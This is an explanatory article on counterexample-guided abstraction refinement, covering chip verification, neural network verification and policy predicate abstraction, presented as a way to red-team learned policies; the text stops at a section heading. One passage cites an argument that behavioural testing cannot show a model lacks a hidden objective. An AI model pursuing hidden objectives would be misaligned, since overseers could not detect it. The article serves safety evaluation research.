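# Abstraction refinement as a method for red-teaming learned policies

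## How the loop works in hardware verification

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a technique from formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a stated requirement. A computer searches a simplified model of the system for failures, then checks each failure against the system itself. If a failure occurs only because of the simplification, the computer adds detail to the part of the model that caused it and searches again. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presented the method for checking chip designs, and developers of software verification tools later adopted it.

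Abstraction refinement is worth considering for AI systems because common ways of testing them can miss serious faults. A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what an agent observes. Examples include the controller of a walking robot and a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. Such systems are commonly tested by red teaming, a deliberate search for situations in which the system behaves unacceptably. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red teams can tailor their inputs to the particular system. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a search that finds no risks does not show that the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about severity,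 noting that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the system can do.

A clean test result is stronger evidence against a common fault than against a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, that it produces harmful output at a given rate and that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, 138 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. If it is one in a thousand, 520 clean prompts only multiply those odds by 0.77. With at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur extends the bound to adaptive red teaming, where the strength of the evidence depends on how much the results differ between safe and unsafe models. Red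 teaming can therefore give good evidence against common faults, but for rare ones a tester needs a far more discriminating search or an argument that does not rest on sampling.

CEGAR grew out of model checking, which treats a system as a collection of states. A state records the value of every variable at one moment, and transitions lead from each state to those that may follow it. A run is a sequence of states joined by transitions, beginning in an initial state. A requirement is a statement about runs, for example that a car never drives while the traffic light is red. The model checker examines every reachable state and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it. Because the search is exhaustive, the method is sound, meaning that a verdict of "safe" is never wrong about the system as modelled.

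The obstacle is the number of states. A toy program with two four-valued variables and one two-valued variable has 32. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the total, so a circuit with 500 latches (memory elements that each hold one bit) has 2^500 possible states, or roughly 10^150. Verification researchers call this the state explosion problem. From 1987 onwards, they eased it by storing sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of lists, which let model checkers handle more than 10^20 states and eventually more than 10^120 on some examples. But the gain was unpredictable, and large industrial designs were often still too large to check.

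### Merging states

An abstraction is a simplified version of the concrete system that is easier to search. Here the concrete system is a circuit; for a learned agent, it would be the policy together with its environment. In 2000, engineers mostly built abstractions by hand, which took creativity and insight into the design. Simplifying always discards information, and a careless simplification can cause both false alarms and missed failures.

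Clarke and colleagues use an over-approximation, an abstraction that keeps every behaviour of the concrete system and may add others. It can raise a false alarm but cannot conceal a real failure. An under-approximation contains only some of the system's behaviours, so any failure found in it is real, but finding none implies nothing about the behaviours left out. Ordinary testing, including red teaming, amounts to an under-approximation because testers examine only some of the runs.

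The specific construction goes by the name of existential abstraction, and the longer journal version of 2003, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, sets it out in full. A function h assigns every concrete state to a group, and the groups become the states of the abstraction. Two rules then fix its behaviour:

- A group A is initial if at least one initial state s has h(s) = A.
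- An abstract transition leads from group A to group B if there are states s and t with h(s) = A, h(t) = B and a concrete transition from s to t.

The word "existential" refers to the "there are" in the second rule, which connects two groups if even a single pair of their members has a transition between them. The function h must also separate states that the requirement distinguishes. If the requirement mentions the colour red, no group may contain both red and non-red states, because it would otherwise be unclear whether a run passing through that group satisfies the requirement.

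If the abstraction is safe, so is the system, because every concrete run has a matching abstract run, formed by replacing each state with the group it belongs to. The first group is initial because the first state is, and each later step is an abstract transition because the concrete step connects a member of one group to a member of the next. The two runs agree on all the conditions in the requirement, so if no abstract run breaks the requirement, no concrete run can. This argument applies to requirements about what happens on every run, but not to a requirement that some run exist, since that run might be one the abstraction added.

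An abstraction can contain a path to an error even when the concrete system has none, as Rümmer (2025) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, so an abstract error path does not prove that the concrete system can reach the error. A transition may enter a group at one state while the next transition leaves from another, and the abstract path treats the two as the same state.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with an American traffic light, which goes from red to green, from green to yellow, and from yellow back to red. The requirement is that the light will always be red again at some later time, and the real light satisfies it. Now let h keep red as its own group and merge green and yellow into a group called "go". The concrete transition from green to yellow starts and ends inside that group, so under the second rule it becomes a transition from "go" to itself. The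 abstraction therefore contains an endless run of red, go, go, go, in which red never returns. A model checker that works on the abstraction will falsely report this run as a violation.

A run like this, which the model checker finds in the abstraction, is called an abstract counterexample. A concrete run that passes through the same groups in the same order is a concretization of it. An abstract counterexample with no concretization is spurious, and the rest of the method deals with spurious counterexamples.

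### The three steps

Clarke and colleagues organise the procedure as follows.

1. Generate an initial abstraction automatically from the text of the design.
2. Run a model checker on the abstraction. If the requirement holds there, it holds for the concrete system and the work is over. If the checker returns a counterexample, look for a concretization. A real counterexample goes to the user, and a spurious one leads to step 3.
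3. Split a group so that the spurious counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

First, the method collects every elementary condition that appears in the requirement or controls a branch in the design. These conditions, called predicates, are either true or false of a given state. The method then groups together states for which every predicate has the same truth value. Suppose that x and y each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and that the predicates are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine possible pairs of values fall into five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) go together because x equals y in both and y is 2 in neither, while (2, 2) is in a group by itself. This grouping preserves how the design branches and discards most of the exact values.

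Abstraction and the use of counterexamples to improve it both predate 2000. In Robert Kurshan's 1994 localization reduction, a verifier began with a few components near the requirement and added variables whenever a counterexample proved spurious. Each variable was either fully present or fully absent. Clarke and colleagues allow many degrees in between and let one grouping depend on several variables together, so that a condition like x < y can define a group directly. The nine pairs of values above can be mapped onto four abstract values in 262,144 ways, but only 64 of these come from mapping x and y separately to two values each. This finer control matters for the third step, because a small change to the grouping keeps the abstraction small.

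### Finding where a false failure goes wrong

The method tests an abstract counterexample by tracing all its candidate runs through the concrete system at once. The counterexample is a sequence of groups of concrete states, A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ. The first set, S₁, contains the initial states in A₁, and each later set Sᵢ contains the states in Aᵢ that can be reached in one transition from some state in Sᵢ₋₁. If none of the sets is empty, the counterexample is real, because a concrete run can be built by working backwards from any state in Sₙ. If Sᵢ is the first empty set, the counterexample is spurious, and Aᵢ₋₁ is called the failure state.

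Their worked example has twelve concrete states, numbered 1 to 12, in four groups of three: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The model checker returns a path through the four groups in order. Following it through the concrete system gives S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6} and S₃ = {9}, and then S₄ is empty. The trouble therefore sits in the third group, whose three members play different parts:

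| State | Can a run along this path reach it? | Does a transition lead on to the fourth group? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | No | Dead-end state |
| 7 | No | Yes | Bad state |
| 8 | No | No | Irrelevant state |

The transition out of the group starts at state 7, but state 9 is the only state in the group that a run can reach. The abstraction combined the two into a path that no run can take. To fix this, h is changed so that no group contains both a dead-end state and a bad state. Once 7 and 9 are in separate groups, the group that runs enter has no transition to the fourth group, so the false path is gone. The placement of state 8 doesn't affect this path.

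A counterexample that loops forever, like the one for the traffic light, can't be checked by following it to its end. Unrolling the loop until the sets begin to repeat could take exponentially many rounds, because one abstract loop may correspond to several concrete loops of different lengths. Clarke and colleagues prove that far fewer rounds are enough. If the smallest group on the loop has m members, a concrete run that goes round the loop m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and the stretch between those visits is a concrete loop. If no concrete run can complete m + 1 rounds, the loop is spurious.

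In the traffic light example, the loop consists only of the group "go", which has two members, so three rounds are enough. From red, the light can enter "go" only at green. The next step leads to yellow and the one after that to red, which is outside the group, so no states are left in the third round. Yellow is the dead-end state. Green is the bad state, because its transition to yellow made "go" appear to lead back to itself. Separating green from yellow restores the original three colours, and the requirement then holds. This system is so small that the refined abstraction is the system itself, so the method saved no work. It saves work when the requirement depends on a small part of a large design, so that most groups never need splitting.

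### Choosing the split

There is usually more than one way to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones. A split that creates few new groups keeps later searches of the abstraction fast, so the ideal is the coarsest split that separates the two. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

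Finding the best way to split a group is NP-hard because of how the method stores groups. If it could store any set of states, it could simply put the dead-end states in one group and everything else in another. To stay within memory, however, it describes each group by separate ranges for separate clusters of variables, so a cut in one range runs through the whole group. A group with two variables can be drawn as a grid in which each cell is a dead-end state, a bad state or an irrelevant one. In a small example with nine cells, one valid set of cuts leaves six groups and a better one leaves four. Two columns may stay together if no row has a dead-end state in one and a bad state in the other. Irrelevant cells make the problem hard because they never conflict with anything, so column 1 may be compatible with column 2, and column 2 with column 3, while columns 1 and 3 conflict. Choosing the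 best grouping is then as hard as dividing a network into the smallest number of sets in which every member is linked to every other, a classic NP-hard problem.

When there are no irrelevant states, there is a single coarsest split, and a fast algorithm finds it. The method therefore counts any irrelevant states as bad and computes the coarsest split for that simpler problem. The result always removes the spurious counterexample, though it may create more groups than necessary. According to the paper, an approximation with a good guarantee is also unlikely to exist, so some rule of thumb is unavoidable. A poor split yields a larger abstraction, which takes more computation, but it doesn't change the method's verdicts because the abstraction is still an over-approximation.

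Verification tools still rely on the same compromise. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) uses refinement to check whether secret data can influence a circuit's outputs. Its two refinement procedures find the smallest change for one counterexample, or for one time step within it, but neither guarantees the smallest change across all counterexamples. The paper also notes that the tool marks whole words of data as secret or not, so a single secret bit taints the rest of its word. This coarseness alone may cause some spurious counterexamples, and no choice of split can remove them, because a refinement procedure can only draw distinctions that its description of the system can express.

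Later versions of the loop derive the new distinctions differently. In the approach Rümmer describes, the verifier writes the spurious path as a logical formula that no concrete run can satisfy. It then extracts a new predicate for each step of the path from the proof that the formula cannot be satisfied. These predicates rule out every abstract error path of the same length, and further rounds deal with any of other lengths. Many newer tools also save a good deal of time by building only the parts of the abstraction that the search visits.

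### The Fujitsu processor

Clarke and colleagues built the method into a prototype called aSMV and compared it with an existing model checker, NuSMV. To make the comparison fair, they gave NuSMV an older reduction, which drops any variable that cannot affect the requirement. The gains were largest on three industrial designs from Synopsys, where the older reduction could not drop any variables and the new method abstracted most of them. On the largest design, it abstracted 173 of 190 variables and cut the running time from 617 to 15. It made little difference on some smaller designs. Building the abstract model used up to 50% more memory, but checking it used only about a tenth as much.

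Their hardest test was a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing. The full design was about 61,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The task was to verify transactions on the buses that carry data between parts of the chip. People did much of the simplifying before the automatic method began. Leaving out three operational units reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path, which was irrelevant to the task. The remaining description had about 500 latches, corresponding to about 350 variables.

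Two leading model checkers, one of them the improved NuSMV, failed on this reduced design. The prototype abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and finished. It also found a subtle error that nobody had found before, even though another team had already checked the design using a model checker guided by hand-written conditions. For red teaming, the error matters more than the speed, because it shows that a method designed for proof can also find faults. However, this is only one design, and people had removed most of the processor by hand. The automatic loop therefore supplied only the last part of the abstraction, and its guarantee covers only the reduced description.

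Language models are now taking over some of that manual work. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to read the design documents and the requirement and identify which signals matter, and a second to simplify the related circuit code. For example, when the requirement concerns only a processor's addition instruction, the second model can replace the subtraction logic with an unknown value. The models may simplify too much or alter logic they should have left alone, so a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, tests each rewrite and accepts only those that over-approximate the original. As long as this check is reliable, the models' mistakes don't affect soundness. If the accepted abstraction is too coarse to prove the requirement, the usual loop refines it. Yan and colleagues report faster proofs and faster bug-finding across several verification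 tasks.

### What the method requires

The loop depends on a formal model, a written requirement and a decidable check. Hardware engineers have all three with little extra work, but someone applying the loop to a learned agent may lack one or more of them.

The verifier builds the groups from the states and transitions in the formal model. For a circuit, the design text is already such a model. The weights of a neural network define a policy just as precisely, but the concrete system also includes the policy's environment, which may be a street, a website or a person. Without a description of every transition the environment allows, a verifier cannot show that an abstraction includes them all, and so cannot infer that the concrete system is safe from the safety of the abstract one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that formal methods can certify well-specified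 components under explicit assumptions, but that end-to-end verification of agents based on language models remains difficult because these models generate their output probabilistically.

A written requirement determines both what counts as a failure and which states may be grouped together. "The light is eventually red" has an exact meaning in every run, but people judging the same transcript may disagree about whether it meets the requirement "The assistant does not deceive its user". Kaur notes that a stricter judge, who flags borderline answers, changes the measured rate of harm even if the model stays the same. Some of the properties that people most want to establish are not visible in single runs. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural evidence suits claims that can be broken down into testable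 parts, but is insufficient for showing that a system has no hidden objective.

A decidable check separates real failures from spurious ones. In a finite circuit, the sets S₁, S₂ and so on always give a definite answer. Software is harder to check, and *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) explains that for C programs the loop may end with a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout that leaves the question open. For a learned agent in an unmodelled environment, the only available check may be to run the agent and watch. If the failure appears, it is real, provided the requirement is clear. If it does not appear, it may be spurious, or the tester may have missed the conditions that cause it. Refining the abstraction at that point risks removing a real failure from the search.

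## Verifying a large network through a smaller one

A single decision by a neural network meets all three requirements of the loop. The weights are an exact formal model, an engineer can specify the desired behavior as a region of inputs and a limit on the output, and running the network on a suspected counterexample shows whether the failure is real. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses these features to apply CEGAR to neural networks. Its abstraction is a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Later papers call the method CEGAR-NN.

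The networks consist of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, which is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A verification query tests whether any input in the chosen region pushes the network's output above a limit c, and the requirement holds if none does. Many requirements fit this form once an engineer adds a few neurons. For example, to check whether output 2 exceeds output 1 or output 3, the engineer can add one neuron that computes ReLU(y₂ − y₁), another that computes ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a third that adds the results. The total is above zero exactly when output 2 exceeds at least one of the other two.

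Verification queries are NP-complete even for simple networks, and the time a solver needs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Verifying a smaller network instead can therefore be much faster, provided that a proof about it also covers the original.

### Labelling the neurons

Guaranteeing that the small network's output is never too low requires knowing how each neuron affects the output, so the method gives every hidden neuron (one between the input and output layers) two labels. The first is "positive" if all the neuron's outgoing weights are positive, and "negative" if they are all negative. The second is "increasing" if raising the neuron's value raises the network's output, and "decreasing" if lowering its value raises the output.

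Most neurons in a trained network fit neither pair of labels, so the method first splits them into copies. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of 2 and −5 becomes two neurons with the same incoming weights, one with the outgoing weight of 2 and the other with −5. The split doesn't change the inputs to the next layer.

The method then works backwards from the output, which is increasing by definition. It splits each positive neuron into a copy that feeds only increasing neurons and a copy that feeds only decreasing ones. Raising the first copy raises increasing neurons, so that copy is increasing, and by the same reasoning the other is decreasing. The method splits negative neurons in the same way, with the directions reversed. One original neuron can become four, so the network may grow to four times its size before it starts to shrink, but it still computes the same function.

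### Merging two neurons

The method merges only neurons that are in the same layer and share both labels. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights for increasing neurons and the smaller for decreasing neurons. In both cases, each outgoing weight is the sum of the two originals.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) gives an example of a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. One hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. On an input of 20, the hidden neurons take the values 200 and 20, and the output is 3 × 200 + 4 × 20 = 680. Both neurons are positive and increasing, so the method may merge them. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 3 + 4 = 7.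 On the same input, it takes the value 200 and the output is 1,400.

Suppose that the output must not exceed 800 for any input from 20 to 21. The original network satisfies this requirement, because its highest output in that range is 714. The small network's output exceeds 800 at input 20, so that input is a spurious counterexample.

Merging the two neurons never lowers the network's output. With the larger incoming weights, the merged neuron's value is at least as high as either original value. The smaller network multiplies this value by 7, whereas the original multiplied one value by 3 and the other by 4. The labels ensure that the remaining layers turn any increase into an equal or higher final output. So if the smaller network's output stays at or below c throughout the input region, the original's must too. Further merges preserve this guarantee because they can't lower the output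 either.

This argument holds only if the incoming values are non-negative. If an input is −1 and the two original neurons give it weights of 4 and −1, they take the values 0 and 1, but a merged neuron with a weight of 4 takes the value 0. This cannot happen in later layers because ReLU never outputs a negative number. In the first hidden layer, the guarantee requires the network's inputs to be non-negative, as pixel brightness values are.

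### Checking the input and restoring neurons

A counterexample from the small network is already an input to the original network, because merging leaves the input layer unchanged. It therefore needs no search for a concretization, unlike an abstract counterexample for a circuit. The method runs the original network on it once. If the output is above the limit, the failure is real. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious.

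Even after a spurious result, some other input in the region may be a real failure. Refinement can't rule out that failure, because each refined network still over-approximates the original.

To refine the network, the method takes an original neuron back out of a merged one. It runs both networks on the spurious counterexample and looks for the neuron that the merge distorted most. For each incoming connection of an original neuron, it multiplies two differences:

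- the difference between the connection's original weight and its weight in the small network;
- the difference between the neuron's original value on this input and the value of the merged neuron.

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three neurons that share two inputs. Their incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). On the spurious input (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The first neuron scores 3 × 3 = 9, its largest product. The second scores 0 because the merge left its weights and value unchanged, and the third scores 2 × 2 = 4. The method therefore restores the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

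If one restoration does not remove the counterexample, the method restores more neurons. The process must end because it can at most restore the whole original network. In the two-neuron example, a single step restores the original network, and the whole process takes longer than checking the original directly.

### Tests on collision avoidance

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, which advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft is nearby. It is a small learned policy divided among 45 networks. Each network takes five sensor readings and scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The labelling step can increase the number of hidden neurons in each network from 300 to about 1,200.

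The researchers added their method to an existing solver called Marabou and compared the combination with Marabou alone. They also compared two ways to build the initial abstraction. One merges as many neurons as possible, leaving at most four in each hidden layer. The other stops merging when one of a set of sample inputs begins to break the requirement in the small network. Merging as many neurons as possible was almost always faster, though the researchers had expected the opposite. It may have needed more rounds of refinement, but each small network was quick to check.

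The main comparison tested two requirements on each of the 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The combination solved 58 of the 90 queries and Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. But the abstract networks used to settle the queries averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (counting inputs and outputs). The method presumably still saved time because many neurons in these larger networks remained merged.

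Another 900 queries tested robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the decision. Each checked whether changing the readings by up to 0.1 could make the runner-up advisory score as well as the chosen one. This time Marabou alone solved more queries within the time limit, 893 against 805 for the combination. On queries that both solved, however, the combination was far faster, with a median time of 0.026 seconds against 15.07 seconds for Marabou.

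### Losing less accuracy

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) removes some of the overhead by showing that the labels "increasing" and "decreasing" are enough for a sound merge, so the initial step at most doubles the network instead of quadrupling it. The paper also adds a second way to remove a neuron, freezing it at a constant. For an increasing neuron, the constant is the highest value it can take in the input region, and for a decreasing neuron it is the lowest. In one example, the original network outputs 5, merging two neurons raises this to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. At each step, the tool estimates which operation will lose less accuracy.

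Their refinement also has to account for the order in which the neurons were merged, since merges in neighbouring layers interfere with each other. Suppose two neurons both feed the same two neurons in the next layer, one with weights of 1 and 0 and the other with weights of 0 and 1. The final connection has a weight of 1 + 1 = 2 if the later pair is merged first, but a weight of 1 if the earlier pair is. The tool therefore records which merges depend on others and undoes them only in a safe order.

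On ACAS Xu, Liu and colleagues' tool ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the two versions of CEGAR-NN at a perturbation of 0.01, the smallest they tried. All three tools solved nearly every query at that size. At 0.04, with an hour for each query, their tool solved 886 of 900, while the two versions of CEGAR-NN solved 327 and 233. Its abstract networks averaged 229 hidden neurons, while CEGAR-NN's averaged 884 and 684, both more than twice as many as in the original network.

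The benefit also depended on how hard the query was. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, Marabou alone was faster at the smallest perturbation, averaging 60 seconds against the new tool's 100. At the largest perturbation, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries within ten hours each, while the new tool solved 20.

Cohen and colleagues kept CEGAR-NN's merging rule but changed the requirement. If merging adds at least d to the output everywhere in the input region, the original network stays within its limit as long as the small network exceeds that limit by no more than d. In the two-neuron example, the original outputs at most 714 and the small network at least 1,400, so d is at least 686. The new limit is 800 + 686 = 1,486. The small network never exceeds 1,470, so the requirement holds without restoring any neurons.

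However, 714 is already below 800, which proves the requirement without the small network. The small network is likewise unnecessary whenever d comes from two overall bounds of this kind. Let U be the upper bound on the original network's output and L the lower bound on the small network's. The new limit is then c + L − U. The small network always outputs at least L, so it can stay within that limit only if U is at most c, and that alone proves the original network safe.

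In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, their method finished 2,674 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618, though CEGAR-NN finished more on one of the three digit networks. It is unclear how many of the additional queries the bounds could have settled alone.

### Checkable proofs and guided splitting

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose that the verifier output a proof for a separate program to check. One part of the proof shows that the small network meets the requirement, and the other shows that it over-approximates the original network. Existing tools can produce the first part, so the paper concentrates on the second.

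The proposal uses a different kind of merge, which groups neurons with similar ranges and replaces their effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, three merged neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so the small network drops them and adds that interval. A checker can repeat this arithmetic for each layer without deciding which neurons to merge. The method is expected to shorten the proof, but the work is at an early stage, with only a toy example and no measurements of proof size or speed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same kind of merge to produce provable explanations of a network's decisions.

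Other verifiers keep every neuron and simplify the arithmetic. When a neuron's sum may be positive or negative, they replace its ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, the verifier splits the problem into one case where the sum is negative and one where it is not, because the ReLU is exactly a straight line in each case. This procedure is called branch and bound, and its speed depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits.

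In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. Suppose one neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and their sums at the counterexample are 8 and 0. The upper line is then off by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so the second has the larger error even though a rule based on width would split the first. The method multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the final bound and splits the neuron with the highest score. It counts only errors in the upper line because the solver can already adjust the lower one.

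On CIFAR-10 Deep, a network that classifies small colour photographs, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 with a standard rule to 8 with the new one. The average time fell much less, from 9.80 seconds to 7.07. The median fell only from 1 branch to 0, so a few hard queries account for most of the difference in average branches. On the Wide network, the new rule was usually faster, but the average number of branches rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because of a few very difficult cases.

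The researchers also tested how much the counterexample contributed by measuring the errors at the centre of the input region instead. This took an average of 11 branches on the Deep network, only slightly more than the 8 needed with the counterexample, but 79,847 on the Wide network. The counterexample therefore helped on the Wide network, while most of the gain on the Deep network came from other parts of the scoring rule.

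### One decision at a time

The sizes below count hidden neurons. Li and colleagues do not give their networks' sizes, so those figures come from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), which describes the standard CIFAR-10 networks with the same names.

| Year | Work | Hidden neurons in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Elboher and colleagues | 300 |
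| 2022 | Cohen and colleagues | 144 to 320 |
| 2022 | Liu and colleagues | 300, 512 and 600 |
| 2025 | Elboher and colleagues | 5 (worked example only) |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues | 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 |

Verification competitions include much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists one with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Network size is only a rough guide to difficulty, however, because some queries on the largest network change a single pixel. The winning tool used branch and bound on the full network, and Li and colleagues built their method into the same tool.

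Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark uses image-classifying transformers cut down to two or three layers, with at most 76,000 parameters. Neuron merging is difficult in transformers because they multiply computed values together. Raising one value may increase the output on some inputs and decrease it on others, so the neuron can't be given a fixed label of "increasing" or "decreasing".

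For red teaming, the form of the query is as much of a limit as the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the competition again used standard file formats for networks and specifications. Each query in the competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and someone still has to choose those conditions. Elboher and colleagues note that the requirements specific to ACAS Xu needed human experts, whereas robustness is desirable for every network and easier to write down. But a robustness proof shows only that the network's decision stays the same near a chosen input, and that decision may be wrong.

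Even a well-chosen requirement covers only one decision. A proof about ACAS Xu can establish that the network advises "clear of conflict" for every distant aircraft in a given region, but not that an aircraft following the advice for a minute will avoid a collision, because each turn changes the next set of readings. The verifier may also find an input that breaks the requirement but would never occur in flight. This is a real failure of the network, but it is spurious for the network and its environment together. To distinguish spurious failures from those that could occur in flight, a verifier has to model how the environment responds to each action and follow the policy over many steps.

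## Grouping the states a neural policy can reach

The most mature tools for verifying learned policies still check single decisions without following their consequences, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). Policy predicate abstraction follows the policy over whole runs. It groups the states of the policy's environment, much as Clarke and colleagues grouped the states of a circuit, and leaves the network at full size, whereas CEGAR-NN merges neurons. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University have developed the method since 2022, and it is the closest existing use of the full loop on neural agents.

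The first version, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann presented in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), needs a policy network, a formal description of the environment, and conditions that define the possible start states and the unsafe states. A state gives each variable a whole number within a fixed range. The description lists the actions, when each is possible and how it changes the variables. An action may have several outcomes; an attempt to move a block, for example, may succeed or fail. The network uses the variables' values to score each action, and the policy chooses the one with the highest score. The policy is safe if no run from any start state reaches an unsafe state, whichever outcomes occur.

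These inputs limit where the method applies. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that a tester needs full access to the network and a formal model of the decision problem. The review also criticises the 2022 version for leaving people to choose the predicates by hand, a step that CEGAR has since automated.

### Keeping only the moves the policy would make

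The predicates are comparisons such as "x is below 7" or "x is at most y", and they sort the states into groups as in the circuit method. The abstraction then has a transition from group A to group B if there is a state s in A for which three things hold:

- the environment allows some action in s;
- that action can lead from s to a state in B;
- the policy chooses that action in s.

The first two conditions are the ordinary rule of existential abstraction. The third is new, and it removes moves that the environment permits but the policy never makes. Without it, an abstraction of a road would always contain a failure, because a road always allows a driver to steer into the barrier. The third condition keeps every move the policy can make, so a "safe" verdict remains sound.

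A solver checks whether each transition exists. Suppose that x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is "x is at least y", and an action lowers x by 1 whenever that predicate is true. The solver must find a state where the predicate is true before the action and false afterwards. The state where x and y are both 1 works, because the action lowers x to 0. If the abstraction ignored the policy, this state would be enough to show that the transition exists. With the policy included, the network must also score this action above all the others. If another action scores higher when x and y are both 1, the solver can try 2 and 2, and so on. A state that meets all three conditions is called a witness for the transition.

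### One decision per query

The main alternative is bounded model checking, which uses a solver to check whether any run of a given length reaches an unsafe state. The policy acts at every step, so the solver query needs a separate copy of the network for each step. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 ReLUs, and the solver may have to consider two cases for each. A query about ten steps therefore contains 1,280 ReLUs. Policy predicate abstraction requires many more queries, but each covers a single decision and contains only 128 ReLUs.

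In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues gave bounded model checking 12 hours per problem. On problems with six or eight blocks, it never got beyond runs of six steps. On a sliding-tile puzzle with the largest networks, it could not finish checking runs of one step. It found some short unsafe runs, but it cannot show that a policy is safe no matter how long it runs.

A general-purpose solver was too slow even for queries with one copy of the network. Marabou, the solver that Elboher and colleagues used for CEGAR-NN, is much faster on neural networks but works with real numbers, while the states here consist of whole numbers. The method therefore starts by treating the variables as real numbers. If the query has no solution even in real numbers, the transition does not exist. If Marabou returns a solution in whole numbers, the transition exists. If it returns a value such as x = 3.5,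 the method splits the query into one with x at most 3 and one with x at least 4, and tries again. This gives the exact answer without using the slower solver on the network.

### A ten-state example

A small example environment has one variable, x, which takes integer values from 0 to 9. State 9 is unsafe, and runs start at 0, 1 or 2. The available actions are to move right by one, move left by one, or jump to 9 from any other state. The policy moves right in states 0 through 4, moves left in 5, 6 and 8, and jumps in 7.

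This policy is safe because from any start state it goes right until it reaches 5, then alternates between 4 and 5 forever. Without the policy, the environment is unsafe because it allows a jump to 9 from every start state.

The verifier begins with the single predicate "x is 9", which puts states 0 to 8 in one group and the unsafe state, 9, in another. The first group contains all the start states and also state 7, from which the policy jumps to 9. The abstraction therefore has a transition from the first group to the second, with state 7 as its witness. This single transition is the abstract counterexample.

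To check the abstract path, the verifier looks for a start state from which a jump leads to 9. Suppose the solver returns 0. The environment allows that jump, but the policy goes right at 0, so the failure is spurious. The verifier then compares state 0, where the policy does not follow the abstract path, with the witness 7, where it does, and adds the predicate "x is below 7" to separate them.

| Predicates | Groups | Moves between groups under the policy |
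|---|---|---|
| x is 9 | 0 to 8; 9 | From 0–8 to 9 |
| x is 9; x is below 7 | 0 to 6; 7 and 8; 9 | From 7–8 to 9 |

In the second abstraction, the group of 7 and 8 still leads to 9, but no run can enter that group. All the start states are in the group from 0 to 6, and the policy never leaves it because it turns left at both 5 and 6. No abstract path leads from the start to the unsafe state, so the policy is safe. The verifier proved this without distinguishing among the first seven states.

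### Two reasons a failure can be false

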